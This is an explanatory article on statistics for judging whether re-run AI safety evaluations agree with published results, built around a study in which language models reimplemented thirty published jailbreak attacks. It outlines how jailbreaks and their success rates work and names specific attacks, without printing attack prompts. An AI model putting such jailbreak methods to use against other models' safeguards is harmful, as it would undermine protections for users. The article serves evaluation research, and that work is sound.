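# Measuring agreement between original and reproduced AI safety evaluation results

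## What it means for a re-run evaluation to agree with the original

Safety evaluations of language models measure how often a model does something it should not, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Testers send the model a fixed list of prompts, label each response, and report the share that received a given label. Developers, researchers and governments use these shares to compare models, rank attacks and check whether a safeguard works. A second team that runs the same evaluation will seldom get exactly the same figure, so someone must decide whether the two figures agree.

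Researchers in natural language processing faced this problem before safety researchers did, and have not settled it. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) collected 513 pairs of scores, each consisting of an original score and the score from an attempt to repeat the work under the same conditions. Only 77 pairs matched exactly. Among the pairs that differed, about a quarter differed by more than 5%. Four teams had re-run the same essay-grading program and found similarly large deviations, yet only one of the four called its reproduction a failure. The stakes are higher in safety research, and the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the claims with the gravest consequences are currently the hardest to reproduce.

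### From prompts to one rate

A common measure in AI safety evaluations is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the steps that produce it. Testers start with a set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with a phishing website. An attack alters each request, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Attacks that try to make a model comply with what it would normally refuse are called jailbreaks. A judge, which may be a person, a text-matching program, a trained classifier or another language model, then labels the model's response a success or a failure. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a response labelled a success, so 58 successes on 200 requests make 29%. Test sets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according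 to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), so changing one label moves the rate by 0.2 to 1 percentage point.

The attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed, so it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets at each request. If a request counts as a success when any one of 392 sampled responses succeeds, a request with a 1% chance per response will succeed about 98% of the time, as Chouldechova and colleagues calculate. Two papers can use the same column heading for a one-attempt figure and a best-of-392 figure. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that the field has no clear, specific method for measuring the rate.

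The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declined. A high rate is desirable on harmful requests but a fault on harmless ones, where researchers call it the over-refusal rate. Tests for over-refusal use innocent prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", a programming question in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). The judge can be a very simple program. The one in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of stock refusals and counts a refusal when the similarity passes a threshold, regardless of what the model writes next. By this measure, one model over-refused on 1.33% of 913 prompts (12 refusals) and another on 1.86% (17 refusals).

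The refusal rate and the success rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because some answers comply only partially. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts, without any attack, to several small models and used a judge to label each response as refuse, partial or comply. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 83.1%, 10.9% and 5.9%. The refusal rate is therefore about 83%, but the rate of harmful answers is about 6% if only full compliance counts and about 17% if partial answers count too.

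Some evaluations grade responses more finely. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, has 500 adversarial prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response. According to Scale Labs, a response's harm score is the percentage of its questions to which a majority of three judge models answer yes, and the average risk score is the mean harm score over all prompts. The average risk score runs from 0 to 100 like a success rate and poses the same problem when somebody re-runs the evaluation, though formulas for the sampling error of a simple proportion do not fit it exactly.

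### Repeating a run and reproducing it

A re-run can keep every condition the same or change some of them. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a term for each case, and both describe precision, meaning how close repeated measurements come to one another. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines repeatability as the precision of measurements that share a procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility is precision across different locations, operators and measuring systems. Both are therefore matters of degree, and neither means much without a list of which conditions changed. Computer scientists have used the terms less consistently. Belz and colleagues found contradictory definitions across six sources, and the Association for Computing Machinery at one point swapped its meanings of "reproduced"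 and "replicated".

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies the metrologists' definitions to language processing, using seven British Museum weighings of one ancient neck ring as an example. Two weighings gave 92 g, and the other five gave between 87.2 and 88.1 g. Different scales may explain some of the small variation, but most of the gap arose because conservators removed dirt and corrosion in 1991, which made the ring lighter. Similarly, when a company updates a model but keeps its name, the re-run measures a changed model, and a difference in results does not mean that either measurement was wrong.

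Changing the evaluation code can change a result as much as changing the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a standard knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Using a different judge also changes the evaluation conditions, since two judges may label the same response differently.

Even a faithful repeat does not return identical labels. Larsen ran every prompt with five random seeds at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word and should in principle give the same answer each time. Depending on the model, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still changed label at least once, which Larsen puts down to rounding in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. At temperature one, where the model samples its words more freely, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Many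 such changes cancel out in the overall rate, but not all of them. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a study of an automated safety audit that scores models from 0 to 100, a single run on the safer models typically lay 8.3 points from the ten-run reference score. For that audit, a gap of eight points between an original and one re-run would be poor evidence that anything had changed. (With nine runs the distance fell to 0.9 points, though the nine came from the same ten and had to land close.)

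### Three situations

The difference between two results is the reproduced result minus the reported one, in percentage points. A positive difference means the re-run gave a higher result, which makes the model look less safe if the metric is attack success rate and less useful if it is over-refusal rate. How the differences can be analyzed depends on how many there are and how detailed the underlying results are.

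Often there is only one published number and one re-run to compare. Inspect Evals includes a re-implementation of the *FORTRESS* benchmark for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. In September 2025 its developers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on the prompts about political violence and terrorism. Their average risk score was 58.5, against a published 59.4 (−0.9), and their over-refusal score was 2.3, against a published 0.76 (+1.5). The over-refusal score tripled, but with 132 prompts in this part of the benchmark, that is the difference between one refusal and three. The developers used the original judge models but wrote their own instructions for them, because the original paper does not specify any, so this was a reproduction and not a repeat. The difference between one pair of scores cannot show whether a shift is lasting or due to chance. It can only be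 judged against how far each score might have moved by chance, which requires the number of prompts or a stated error. The developers give an error of ±3.6 for their risk score, but the published score they compare it with has none beside it.

A team that re-runs many published evaluations once each, as Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did with thirty attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, can use the average and spread of the differences to estimate how far off its next re-run is likely to be. This estimate describes the team's way of re-running attacks, so a small average difference does not excuse a 15-point miss on a particular attack.

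If both teams kept the label for every prompt, they can compare the runs prompt by prompt. Suppose two runs on the same 200 prompts have 30 successes in common, 10 that occur only in the original and 14 that occur only in the re-run. The success rate rises by only 2 points, from 20% to 22%, yet 24 prompts, or 12% of the set, changed label. Readers can't see this from the two rates alone, and it matters if they want to know which requests get through. Teams often lack the records for such a comparison. The shared format that Batzner and colleagues propose for evaluation results makes individual outputs optional. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not enough.

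### Systematic error and scatter

If five re-runs differ from their originals by +4, +5, +5, +5 and +6 points, they score consistently high, as they might if the new judge were more lenient. Subtracting five points from each re-run brings every pair to within a point. Differences of −10, +9, −8, +10 and −1 points average zero, and subtracting a constant would not bring those pairs into agreement. JCGM calls an error systematic if it stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and random if it varies unpredictably. The estimate of the systematic part is called bias, and metrologists measure it from a reference value. Two runs of a safety evaluation have no such reference, so bias can only mean the average difference between them, and a bias of +5 does not show which run is inaccurate.

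The published figure can be wrong, just as the re-run can. Chouldechova and colleagues treat any attack success rate as an estimate of an unobserved quantity, the probability that the attack would succeed by a perfect standard of success. An imperfect judge shifts the estimate. Suppose that an attack truly succeeds on 10% of requests, and that the judge recognises 90% of the real successes but also passes 20% of the failures. The expected rate is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 27%. Two teams using this judge could both report 27%, even though the true rate is 17 points lower.

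Agreement is how close two measurements are to each other, and accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. Re-running an evaluation directly tests only agreement. Two teams can get the same inaccurate result if they use the same poorly chosen prompts. For example, one published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues inspected includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and every team that re-runs the set can count a harmless answer to it as a success. Disagreement does not show which result is right either, because the second team may have introduced a bug or removed one.

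Medicine faces the same problem when a new instrument might replace an old one. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) describes a comparison of two meters, one established and one new, that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Both meters are used on the same people, nobody knows the true values, and the question is whether the new meter can replace the old one without causing trouble in treatment. Bland and Altman distinguish this from calibration, in which the tester already knows the quantity, and note that if one meter's readings on the same person vary a lot, it must also agree poorly with any other meter. In a safety re-run, the original procedure corresponds to the old meter, the new procedure to the new meter, and the thirty attacks to the patients. If both teams kept their labels, the prompts can be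 treated as the patients instead. The analogy is imperfect because a clinic compares one old meter with one new one, while thirty published rates may come from thirty teams that each used their own procedure.

Several statistics can summarise such comparisons. Bias, the mean of the signed differences, shows whether re-runs tend to come out higher or lower. The mean absolute error ignores the signs, so differences in opposite directions do not cancel. Limits of agreement, the clinical method, give a range that should contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normal. The concordance correlation coefficient measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely pairs of results lie to the line on which both are equal. The coefficient of variation, which Belz uses for language-processing scores, is the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their mean. To judge agreement with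 any of these, the team also needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will count as agreement, and has to choose it before running anything.

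## Average signed difference and average absolute difference

Jailbreak Foundry is a system in which language models read a paper about a jailbreak and write a program that carries it out. The program runs under the paper's test conditions. Fang and colleagues used the system to reproduce thirty published attacks and found that the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the reported ones, a difference called the bias. The mean absolute error for the same attacks is almost 6 points. A reader who saw only the bias would expect much closer agreement than most of the attacks show.

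### The thirty re-runs

The system uses three language models. Gemini 3 Pro reads the paper and writes a plan, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet turns the plan into code. GPT-5.1 Codex then compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it, and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack. For 22 of the attacks, official code was available, and the system could consult it where the paper was vague. It still wrote its own version, so these were reproductions rather than reruns of the original code. For the other eight attacks, it had only the text of the paper.

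Fang and colleagues considered only attacks whose papers gave results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two widely used lists of harmful requests. If a paper reported several results, they took the one from its main table for the most recent of OpenAI's GPT models. They tried to match the prompts, the target model, the attack's parameters and the definition of success. They matched the judge and its scoring instructions "whenever feasible", so an unknown number of attacks may have had a different judge in the reproduction. They warn that some papers omit details such as retry rules, and that commercial models can answer differently from one call to the next.

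The thirty published rates are not comparable with one another. In a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fang and colleagues gave the example of two attacks, QueryAttack and Past Tense. QueryAttack has a reported rate of 82.2%, measured on AdvBench against GPT-4, and Past Tense has a reported rate of 88.0%, measured on JailbreakBench against GPT-4o. Because the benchmarks and target models differ, the higher rate does not show that Past Tense is the stronger attack. But each rate can be compared with its own re-run, and subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes the attacks hard to compare. The analysis therefore starts from these differences rather than from the rates.

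The matching has at least one gap that could push results in a single direction. Under the instructions given to the coding model, the program should drop a request from the calculation when a call to a language model keeps failing. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and calls keep failing on another five. Dropping those five gives 60 out of 95, or 63.2%, while a team that counted them as failed attacks would report 60%. Fang and colleagues do not report how often calls failed, and the effect may be negligible. An average of signed differences can detect a small procedural difference like this if it affects many attacks.

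The differences ranged from −16.0 to +20.0 points. The table gives seven of the thirty, including both extremes.

| Attack | Difference (points) | What Fang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | +20.0 | The new program retried failed steps more reliably |
| ReNeLLM | +13.5 | Passed a check against the official code, 13 of 16 marks |
| ABJ | +4.9 | Passed the same check, 12 of 16 |
| DeepInception | +0.4 | Passed, 16 of 16 |
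| TrojFill | −6.3 | Passed, 15 of 16 |
| SCP | −11.8 | One of two large shortfalls that remained |
| ISA | −16.0 | A repair attempt did not help |

The check in the right-hand column was a manual comparison of four programs with the original researchers' code, on eight criteria worth two marks each. All four passed. The program with the lowest mark differed from the published rate by 4.9 points, and one with a higher mark differed by 13.5. Four programs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a program's result can differ greatly from the published rate without an obvious error in the code.

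### Bias

The bias equals the average reproduced rate minus the average reported rate. If two teams each publish an average over the same thirty attacks, matching averages show only that the bias is zero.

Bias is most useful when something has moved every result in the same direction, as a change of judge often does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers sent each harmful request several times, unaltered. The success rate was 100% when the judge was a program that looked for phrases of refusal, 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers by a stricter standard, and 42% in an informal manual review. The phrase check counts any answer without a refusal as a success, even an evasive or incoherent one, so its errors mostly inflate the success rate. If a team re-ran thirty attacks with the stricter judge, most of its rates would fall.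 The bias would be large and negative, and the team would know to look for a common cause.

The bias is easy to interpret when the differences all have the same sign. Its size then equals the mean absolute error, and either number describes the results well. The mean absolute error is larger than the size of the bias when some re-runs are too high and others too low.

Four rows of the table show how far apart the average signed difference and the average absolute difference can be. The reproduced result was higher than the original by 20.0 points for SATA-MLM and 13.5 for ReNeLLM, and lower by 16.0 for ISA and 11.8 for SCP. The average signed difference, or bias, is only +1.4 points because the positive and negative differences mostly cancel, while the average absolute difference is 15.3 points.

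The same thing can happen to whole groups of results. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues had the system write the program twice, once with the official code to consult and once from the paper alone. The average published rate for the five was 77.0%. With the code the re-runs averaged 86.3%, a bias of +9.3, and without it they averaged 66.5%, a bias of −10.5. Somebody who pooled all ten re-runs would get a bias of −0.6 and might conclude that the system reproduces attacks faithfully, when in fact it overshot by one method and undershot by the other. (The five are not typical. Fang and colleagues chose some of them because their rates had risen most.)

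Over all thirty attacks, the positive and negative differences almost cancelled out. Fang and colleagues count 16 positive differences and 14 negative ones, but by the published rates 14 re-runs were higher, 14 were lower and two were equal. Fang and colleagues presumably counted the ties as positive. Either way, there is no sign that a judge or setting shifted all the results in one direction.

The bias of +0.26 points is an estimate from thirty attacks, and another thirty would have given a different figure. The paper gives no margin of error, but the published rates are enough to calculate one. The differences have a standard deviation of about 8.2 points, and dividing that by the square root of 30 gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Multiplying the standard error by 2.05, the usual factor for a sample of this size, gives a margin of error of 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for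 the bias runs from about −2.8 to +3.3 points.

This interval is wide compared with the estimate, so the data don't justify the two decimal places in "+0.26". They are compatible with a system that has no bias, one that inflates success rates by 3 points, or one that deflates them by almost as much. If a lenient judge had added 4 points to every rate, a study of thirty attacks with this much scatter would detect it only about three times in four. With the same scatter, a team would need about 260 attacks to estimate the bias to within 1 point either way.

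The interval may even be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the thirty differences are independent, and some of the attacks are variants of one another. SATA and JailCon each appear in two versions, and the 22 attacks with official code come from only 19 codebases. If the system misreads something that two variants share, it will probably make the same error in both, so the thirty attacks would provide less information than thirty unrelated ones.

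The interval applies only to the average, though it is also easy to misread as a range for individual results. It is therefore not surprising that ISA's −16.0 is far outside it. Limits of agreement give the much wider range in which individual differences should fall.

### Mean absolute error and its relatives

The mean absolute error measures how far this system's re-runs typically land from the published figures. It is more useful than the bias to someone deciding whether to rely on a reproduced attack in place of the original, because a re-run that is 12 points too low and another attack's re-run that is 12 points too high cancel out in the bias, even though each is still off by 12 points.

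Fang and colleagues give a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points in the body of the paper, after the bias and the range. The abstract, the conclusion and the list of results in the conference talk give only the bias, +0.26. The lay summary on the conference's website describes the re-runs as "usually matching" the published success rates.

Whether the original and reproduced results usually match depends on how a match is defined. The next table compares the published summary with a recalculation from the paper's two columns of rates. Of the figures in the last column, only the bias and the mean absolute error appear in the paper.

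| Statistic | Published | Recalculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| 95% confidence interval for the bias | none | −2.8 to +3.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Median absolute difference | none | 4.2 |
| Root mean square error | none | 8.1 |
| Re-runs within 2 points | none | 13 of 30 |
| Re-runs within 5 points | none | 18 of 30 |
| Re-runs within 10 points | none | 24 of 30 |

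The median absolute difference is the middle value when the misses are sorted by size. Half of the re-runs came within about 4.2 points of the original. The median is lower than the mean because a few large misses pull the mean up. It would be the same if SATA-MLM had missed by 60 points instead of 20, so it describes a typical attack well but doesn't show how far off the worst re-runs were.

The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. The four largest misses in the first table make up about a third of the sum of absolute differences but about half of the sum of squared differences. If all thirty re-runs had missed by the same amount, the mean absolute error and the root mean square error would be equal, so the gap between 5.9 and 8.1, their respective values, is a sign that the misses were uneven.

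The square of the root mean square error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the differences (computed by dividing by 30, not 29). Here the total is about 66, of which the squared bias contributes 0.07, so practically all of the disagreement is scatter. Subtracting a constant from every reproduced rate, which would correct for a lenient judge, would barely reduce the error.

The share of re-runs within a given margin is the easiest of these figures to understand. It also shows how uneven the results were, with 13 re-runs within 2 points and six off by more than 10. But the share depends on the margin. The same study has a success rate of 43% at 2 points, 60% at 5 and 80% at 10, so a team that picked its margin after seeing the results could choose the success rate it preferred.

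Some of the close matches may also have been easy to achieve because the published success rate was near 100%. If an attack succeeds on 98% of requests in the original study, a re-run can be at most 2 points higher, however much stronger the new program is. A small absolute difference is therefore better evidence of a faithful reproduction when the published rate is 55% than when it is 98%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a result near the ceiling is weak evidence that the program is faithful, and give this as one reason for checking the code of some attacks separately.

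### Why a faithful re-run still has an error

The mean absolute error would not be zero even if the system had copied every attack perfectly, because two runs of the same program usually give somewhat different rates. Averaging over more attacks cancels more of these chance differences in the bias, but not in the mean absolute error.

Suppose that chance alone makes the differences vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. If they are roughly normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 times that, or 2.4 points. With thirty attacks, the bias would typically be within about half a point of zero, and with three thousand it would be closer still. The mean absolute error would be about 2.4 points in both cases, although the estimate would be more precise with three thousand attacks.

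Fang and colleagues give a small example of how chance can affect success rates. Past Tense rewords a request up to 20 times and stops at the first success. They ran the original program and their own on three requests and got the same outcomes from both, two successes and one failure. But for one of the successes, the original program needed one rewording and the new one needed three. With a limit of two rewordings, the new program would have failed on that request, and the success rates would have differed even though both programs followed the same method.

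Part of a mean absolute error of 5.9 points is therefore the amount by which two faithful runs would have differed anyway, rather than bad copying. The size of that part depends on the number of prompts and on the rates, and has to be estimated separately. Even without that estimate, zero is the right baseline for the bias but not for the mean absolute error.

The mean absolute error also leaves out the direction of the misses. If all thirty re-runs had come out exactly 5.9 points too high, the mean absolute error would be the same as it is now, but a single correction would fix all thirty, and the programs would make a new model look consistently less safe than the original programs would. The mean absolute error doesn't show the worst cases either. Twenty-seven perfect matches and three misses of 59 points would also average 5.9. Listing the largest misses by name, as Fang and colleagues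 do for ISA and SCP, takes one line of text and shows the worst cases better than any further average could.

### Three rows that do not add up

The published mean absolute gap of 5.7 differs from the recalculated 5.9 because the paper's results table is inconsistent. The table lists the reported rate, the reproduced rate and the difference for each attack, but in three rows (QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill) the printed difference does not equal the reproduced rate minus the reported rate. The 5.7 follows from the printed differences, while the bias of +0.26 follows from the rates.

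The two headline statistics therefore use slightly different data, and it isn't certain which version is correct. For QueryAttack, the reported rate in the table is 82.2%, the same figure Fang and colleagues gave in their talk. This is slight evidence for the rates over the printed difference, at least for that row. The recalculated statistics above use the rates throughout.

The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusions, since nobody would make a different decision based on whether the mean absolute error is 5.7 or 5.9. But readers can find the error and calculate the confidence interval only because the paper prints both rates for every attack, not just the summary figures.

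### A repair rule that works in one direction

Some of the thirty results come from patched programs rather than first attempts. When a re-run's success rate was more than 10 points below the published rate, Fang and colleagues had another AI agent, Claude Code, look for the reason. The agent compared the program with the plan and any official code, listed the differences that might explain the shortfall, and patched the program. The patched program then ran under the same conditions, and it replaced the first version only if its success rate was at least as high.

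Six attacks went through this process and five improved. According to Fang and colleagues, the average gap for the six shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Because these six are a fifth of all the attacks, their average gain of 8.6 points raised the overall bias by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the bias would have been about −1.5 instead of +0.26. However, the rates in the table give the six an average gap of −5.7 after repair, which would mean the repairs raised the overall bias by about 2.1 points. The repairs also reduced the mean absolute error, by up to 1.7 points on the published figures.

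The repair rule did not cover results that were too high. SATA-MLM (+20.0) and ReNeLLM (+13.5) both exceeded their originals by more than the 10-point threshold, but neither was a candidate for repair. The test for keeping a patch was also one-sided. It required only that the new signed gap be no lower than the old one, so a patch that turned a 12-point shortfall into a 30-point excess would have passed.

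The rule is defensible if the purpose is to build working attacks. A program that falls well short of the published rate probably contains a mistake, and a weak copy of an attack would make the models tested with it look safer than they are. In the six repaired cases, the agent looked for specific differences in the code, and Fang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that such differences mainly caused the shortfalls. A tester who wants to find weaknesses has less reason to worry about an unexpectedly strong copy.

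When measuring agreement, a reproduced rate above the original is as much a departure as one below it. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's higher rate partly to stronger retries, which reduced the number of invalid or refused responses. The stronger retries may well be an improvement, but the original program did not have them. If a re-run of a safety evaluation can be corrected only upwards, a bias near zero is partly a product of the correction. The correction also partly explains the low number of large shortfalls, since at least six attacks started more than 10 points below their published rates and only two ended there.

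Some of the improvement may also have been luck. A very low result is more likely to have come from an unlucky run, so a second run of the same program would tend to score higher even if the code hadn't changed. Keeping the better of two runs also raises the result. If a single run's rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the better of two runs is on average 2.3 points above the true rate. An average gain of 8.6 points is probably too large to be luck alone, but rerunning the unrepaired programs would show how much of it was luck.

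The earlier exchange between the coding model and the checking model does not raise the same concern, because only the repair step used the published result as a target. The checking model compared the code with the plan and did not use the success rate to decide whether to accept a program. Fang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the number of rounds a program needed and how well the attack later performed (r = 0.19, p = 0.33).

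Fang and colleagues again treat a higher success rate as a better reproduction in a smaller experiment, which tested how much each part of their system mattered. They replaced or removed the planning, coding and checking models one at a time and re-ran three attacks, including ReNeLLM. The full system had given ReNeLLM a rate of 72.4%. The five altered systems gave between 54% and 66%, which Fang and colleagues count as losses. But the published rate was 58.9%, going by the 13.5-point difference, and all five altered systems came closer to it than the full one did. The closest, at 58%, had no planning model. These were single runs, so the order might change if they were repeated, and the other two attacks give no reason to think the system works better without planning. The case does show that a system can move towards the published rate by getting worse, and that neither the bias nor the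 mean absolute error can distinguish this from a more faithful reproduction.

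## Limits of agreement

The limits of agreement are two numbers between which about 95% of individual differences should fall. They give the range in which a single re-run is likely to land, which the bias and the mean absolute error do not. For example, someone who re-runs one attack and gets 70% may want to know whether the published rate could plausibly have been 60% or 95%. Clinicians have the same need when they take one reading with a new instrument, and the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland developed the method for this purpose. They proposed it to other statisticians in *Measurement in Medicine* in 1983 and presented it to doctors in 1986, with the two peak flow meters as their main example.

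### The clinical argument

Two instruments almost never give identical readings for everybody, so Bland and Altman ask how far the new reading is likely to be from the old one. A clinic probably could not replace one peak flow meter with another if their readings could differ by 100 litres a minute, but it could if they rarely differed by more than 10, because so small a difference would not change any decision about a patient.

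Bland tested both meters on 17 colleagues and relatives. The average difference was only 2.1 litres a minute, but the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8, so the limits of agreement were about −80 and +76. Someone who scored 400 on the old meter could score anywhere from about 325 to 480 on the new one. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use.

Bland and Altman's other example had the opposite result. A non-invasive device for measuring oxygen in the blood differed from an established monitor by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, so there was almost certainly a bias. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and +2.8 points. They concluded that the new device could replace the old one, because an error of that size would not matter to any patient. Knowing whether a method has a detectable bias is therefore not enough to judge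 whether it is good enough for individual readings.

### Calculating the limits for thirty attacks

Fang and colleagues did not calculate limits of agreement for their thirty re-runs. The figures below are calculated from the reported and reproduced rates in their paper.

The first step is to plot one point for each attack, with the average of the reported and reproduced rates on the horizontal axis and the reproduced rate minus the reported rate on the vertical axis. SATA-MLM had a reported rate of 68% and a reproduced rate of 88%, so its point is at (78, +20). Plotting one rate against the other would show the same information, but the points would cluster along a diagonal and the differences would be hard to see.

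The second step is to calculate the bias, which is +0.26 points, and the standard deviation of the differences, which is 8.2 points. To get the standard deviation, one subtracts the bias from each difference, squares the results, adds them up, divides by 29 (one less than the number of attacks) and takes the square root.

The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, or 0.26 ± 16.1, which gives a range of −15.9 to +16.4 points. For an attack with a published rate of 70%, the re-run could plausibly give a rate from 54% to 86%. The bias of +0.26 points, calculated from the same thirty differences, does not show this spread.

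Three attacks are outside the limits, more than the one or two expected. SATA-MLM, at +20.0, is clearly outside. ISA (−16.0) and SATA-ELP (+16.4) are outside by less than 0.2 points, and both would be inside if the multiplier were rounded to 2, as Bland and Altman often do. The count is too sensitive to such choices to be very informative.

### How precise the limits are

A different sample of thirty attacks would have given different limits. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as roughly √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. The bias has a variance of s²/n, and s has a variance of about s²/(2n). Each limit is the bias plus or minus 1.96s, so its variance is about s²/n + 1.96² × s²/(2n), or 2.9s²/n, which rounds to 3s²/n.

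With thirty attacks, the standard error of each limit is 2.6 points, and multiplying by 2.05 gives a margin of 5.3 points on either side. The lower limit could be from −21.2 to −10.5, and the upper limit from +11.1 to +21.7. Even with the narrowest limits in these ranges, a re-run could differ from the original by more than 10 points in either direction. Estimating each limit to within 2 points would require about 195 attacks with the same scatter.

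Like the confidence interval for the bias, these margins may be too narrow because some of the attacks are related. The two versions of SATA, which share a codebase, have the two largest positive differences and account for about a third of the sum of squared differences. Without them, the limits would be −14.5 and +12.4, a range more than 5 points narrower. There is no good reason to exclude the pair, since a user may well meet a similar attack, but its effect shows how much limits from thirty attacks depend on a few of them. The limits also describe the system after its repair step, which had already reduced some of the largest shortfalls.

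### Checking for a trend

One pair of limits can describe all thirty attacks only if the bias and scatter of the differences are the same for weak and strong attacks. The plot is mainly used to check this. If the points slope up or down, the bias changes with the success rate, and if they fan out, the scatter changes with it.

The difference tends to fall slightly as the average rate rises, by about 1.4 points for every 10 points (a slope of −0.14). The correlation is −0.23, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −0.36 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with both no trend and a trend strong enough to matter.

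The result would have looked quite different with the published rate on the horizontal axis. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, show that this choice is misleading, even though the published rate is what the re-run is supposed to match. If chance raises a published rate by 5 points, the attack's point moves 5 to the right and 5 down, because the vertical axis shows the re-run rate minus the published rate. When chance lowers the published rate, the point moves left and up. Chance alone therefore produces a downward slope, even if the two methods agree equally well at every level.

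Bland and Altman illustrate this with 200 blood pressure readings taken at the finger and the arm. The difference between the two had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading but +0.44 with the finger reading. Someone could have reported a significant trend in either direction by choosing which reading to plot the difference against. The correlation with the average was +0.17, which weakly suggests that the bias grew with blood pressure.

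The thirty attacks show the same effect. The differences correlate at −0.48 with the published rates (p < 0.01) and at +0.06 with the reproduced rates. A researcher who plotted the differences against the published rates might conclude that the system weakens strong attacks and strengthens weak ones. By Bland and Altman's formula, data like these would show a correlation of about −0.28 even without a real trend. Plotting the differences against the average of the two rates is safer because the effects of random error largely cancel out, as long as both rates have about the same amount of it.

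The differences vary less at high success rates. Their standard deviation is 5.1 points among the fifteen attacks with the highest averages (89.9% or more) and 10.2 points among the other fifteen. The limits of −15.9 and +16.4 are therefore too wide for the strongest attacks and too narrow for the rest.

### Why success rates are a special case

Unlike a peak flow reading, a success rate has a fixed maximum of 100%. FlipAttack and GTA both had published rates of 100%, so their re-runs could only match or fall below them (they came out at 98% and 100%, respectively). For 19 of the 30 attacks, adding the upper limit of 16.4 points to the published rate gives a result above 100%. For example, the range for an attack published at 98% would end at 114.4%.

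The 100% ceiling also limits the differences that can appear on the plot. If the two rates average 95%, they can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and if they average 99%, by at most 2. The plotted points must therefore lie within a triangle that narrows to zero width at 100%. The same narrowing occurs near zero, which affects over-refusal rates because most are only a few percent.

Chance variation also shrinks near the ends of the scale. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a success rate is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but 1.4 points if it is 98%. Two runs of a very strong attack would therefore have similar success rates even without a ceiling.

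As a result, the thirty differences are not normally distributed, although the 1.96 in the formula depends on normality. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8.2 would put about six of them within 2 points of zero, but thirteen fall in that range. The distribution has a tall peak, made up mostly of attacks near the ceiling, and wide tails, made up mostly of attacks further below it.

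Bland and Altman thought that simple limits would tend to be too wide when the scatter changes in a complicated way. This would be a safe error, because limits that are too wide would not lead anyone to accept a poor method. When many evaluation results are near 100%, however, the limits are too wide near the ceiling but too narrow for attacks in the middle of the range, because the results near the ceiling pull down the overall standard deviation. A team could then accept a re-run of a mid-range attack on the basis of scatter that it measured mainly on very strong attacks.

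### Limits that change with the rate

When the scatter of the differences between two methods grows in proportion to the measurement, Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms. In one of their examples, two ultrasound methods measured how fast heart muscle fibres shorten, and the differences were larger in hearts with higher readings. On the log scale, the limits were −0.098 and +0.106. Converted back, these limits mean that one method would usually give between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's result. They advise against any other transformation because the results are hard to interpret when converted back.

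Taking logarithms of high success rates would make the scatter more uneven, because logarithms compress large values more than small ones, and the large values here already have the least scatter. Logarithms might suit over-refusal rates of a few percent, where a ratio is often more natural than a difference, but they are undefined for a rate of zero.

Two other transformations are designed for proportions. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a rate of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 2.94. The logit is undefined at 100%, which occurs in four of the thirty pairs. The usual remedy adds half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of prompts. A perfect score becomes 5.3 with 100 prompts and 4.6 with 50.

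The arcsine transformation avoids this problem. It takes the square root of the rate, written as a fraction, and finds the angle whose sine equals that number. Rates of 0% and 100% become 0 and 1.571 radians (a right angle). Among the thirty attacks, the standard deviation of the transformed differences is 0.123 for the fifteen with the highest averages and 0.124 for the other fifteen. On the original scale, one group's standard deviation was twice the other's.

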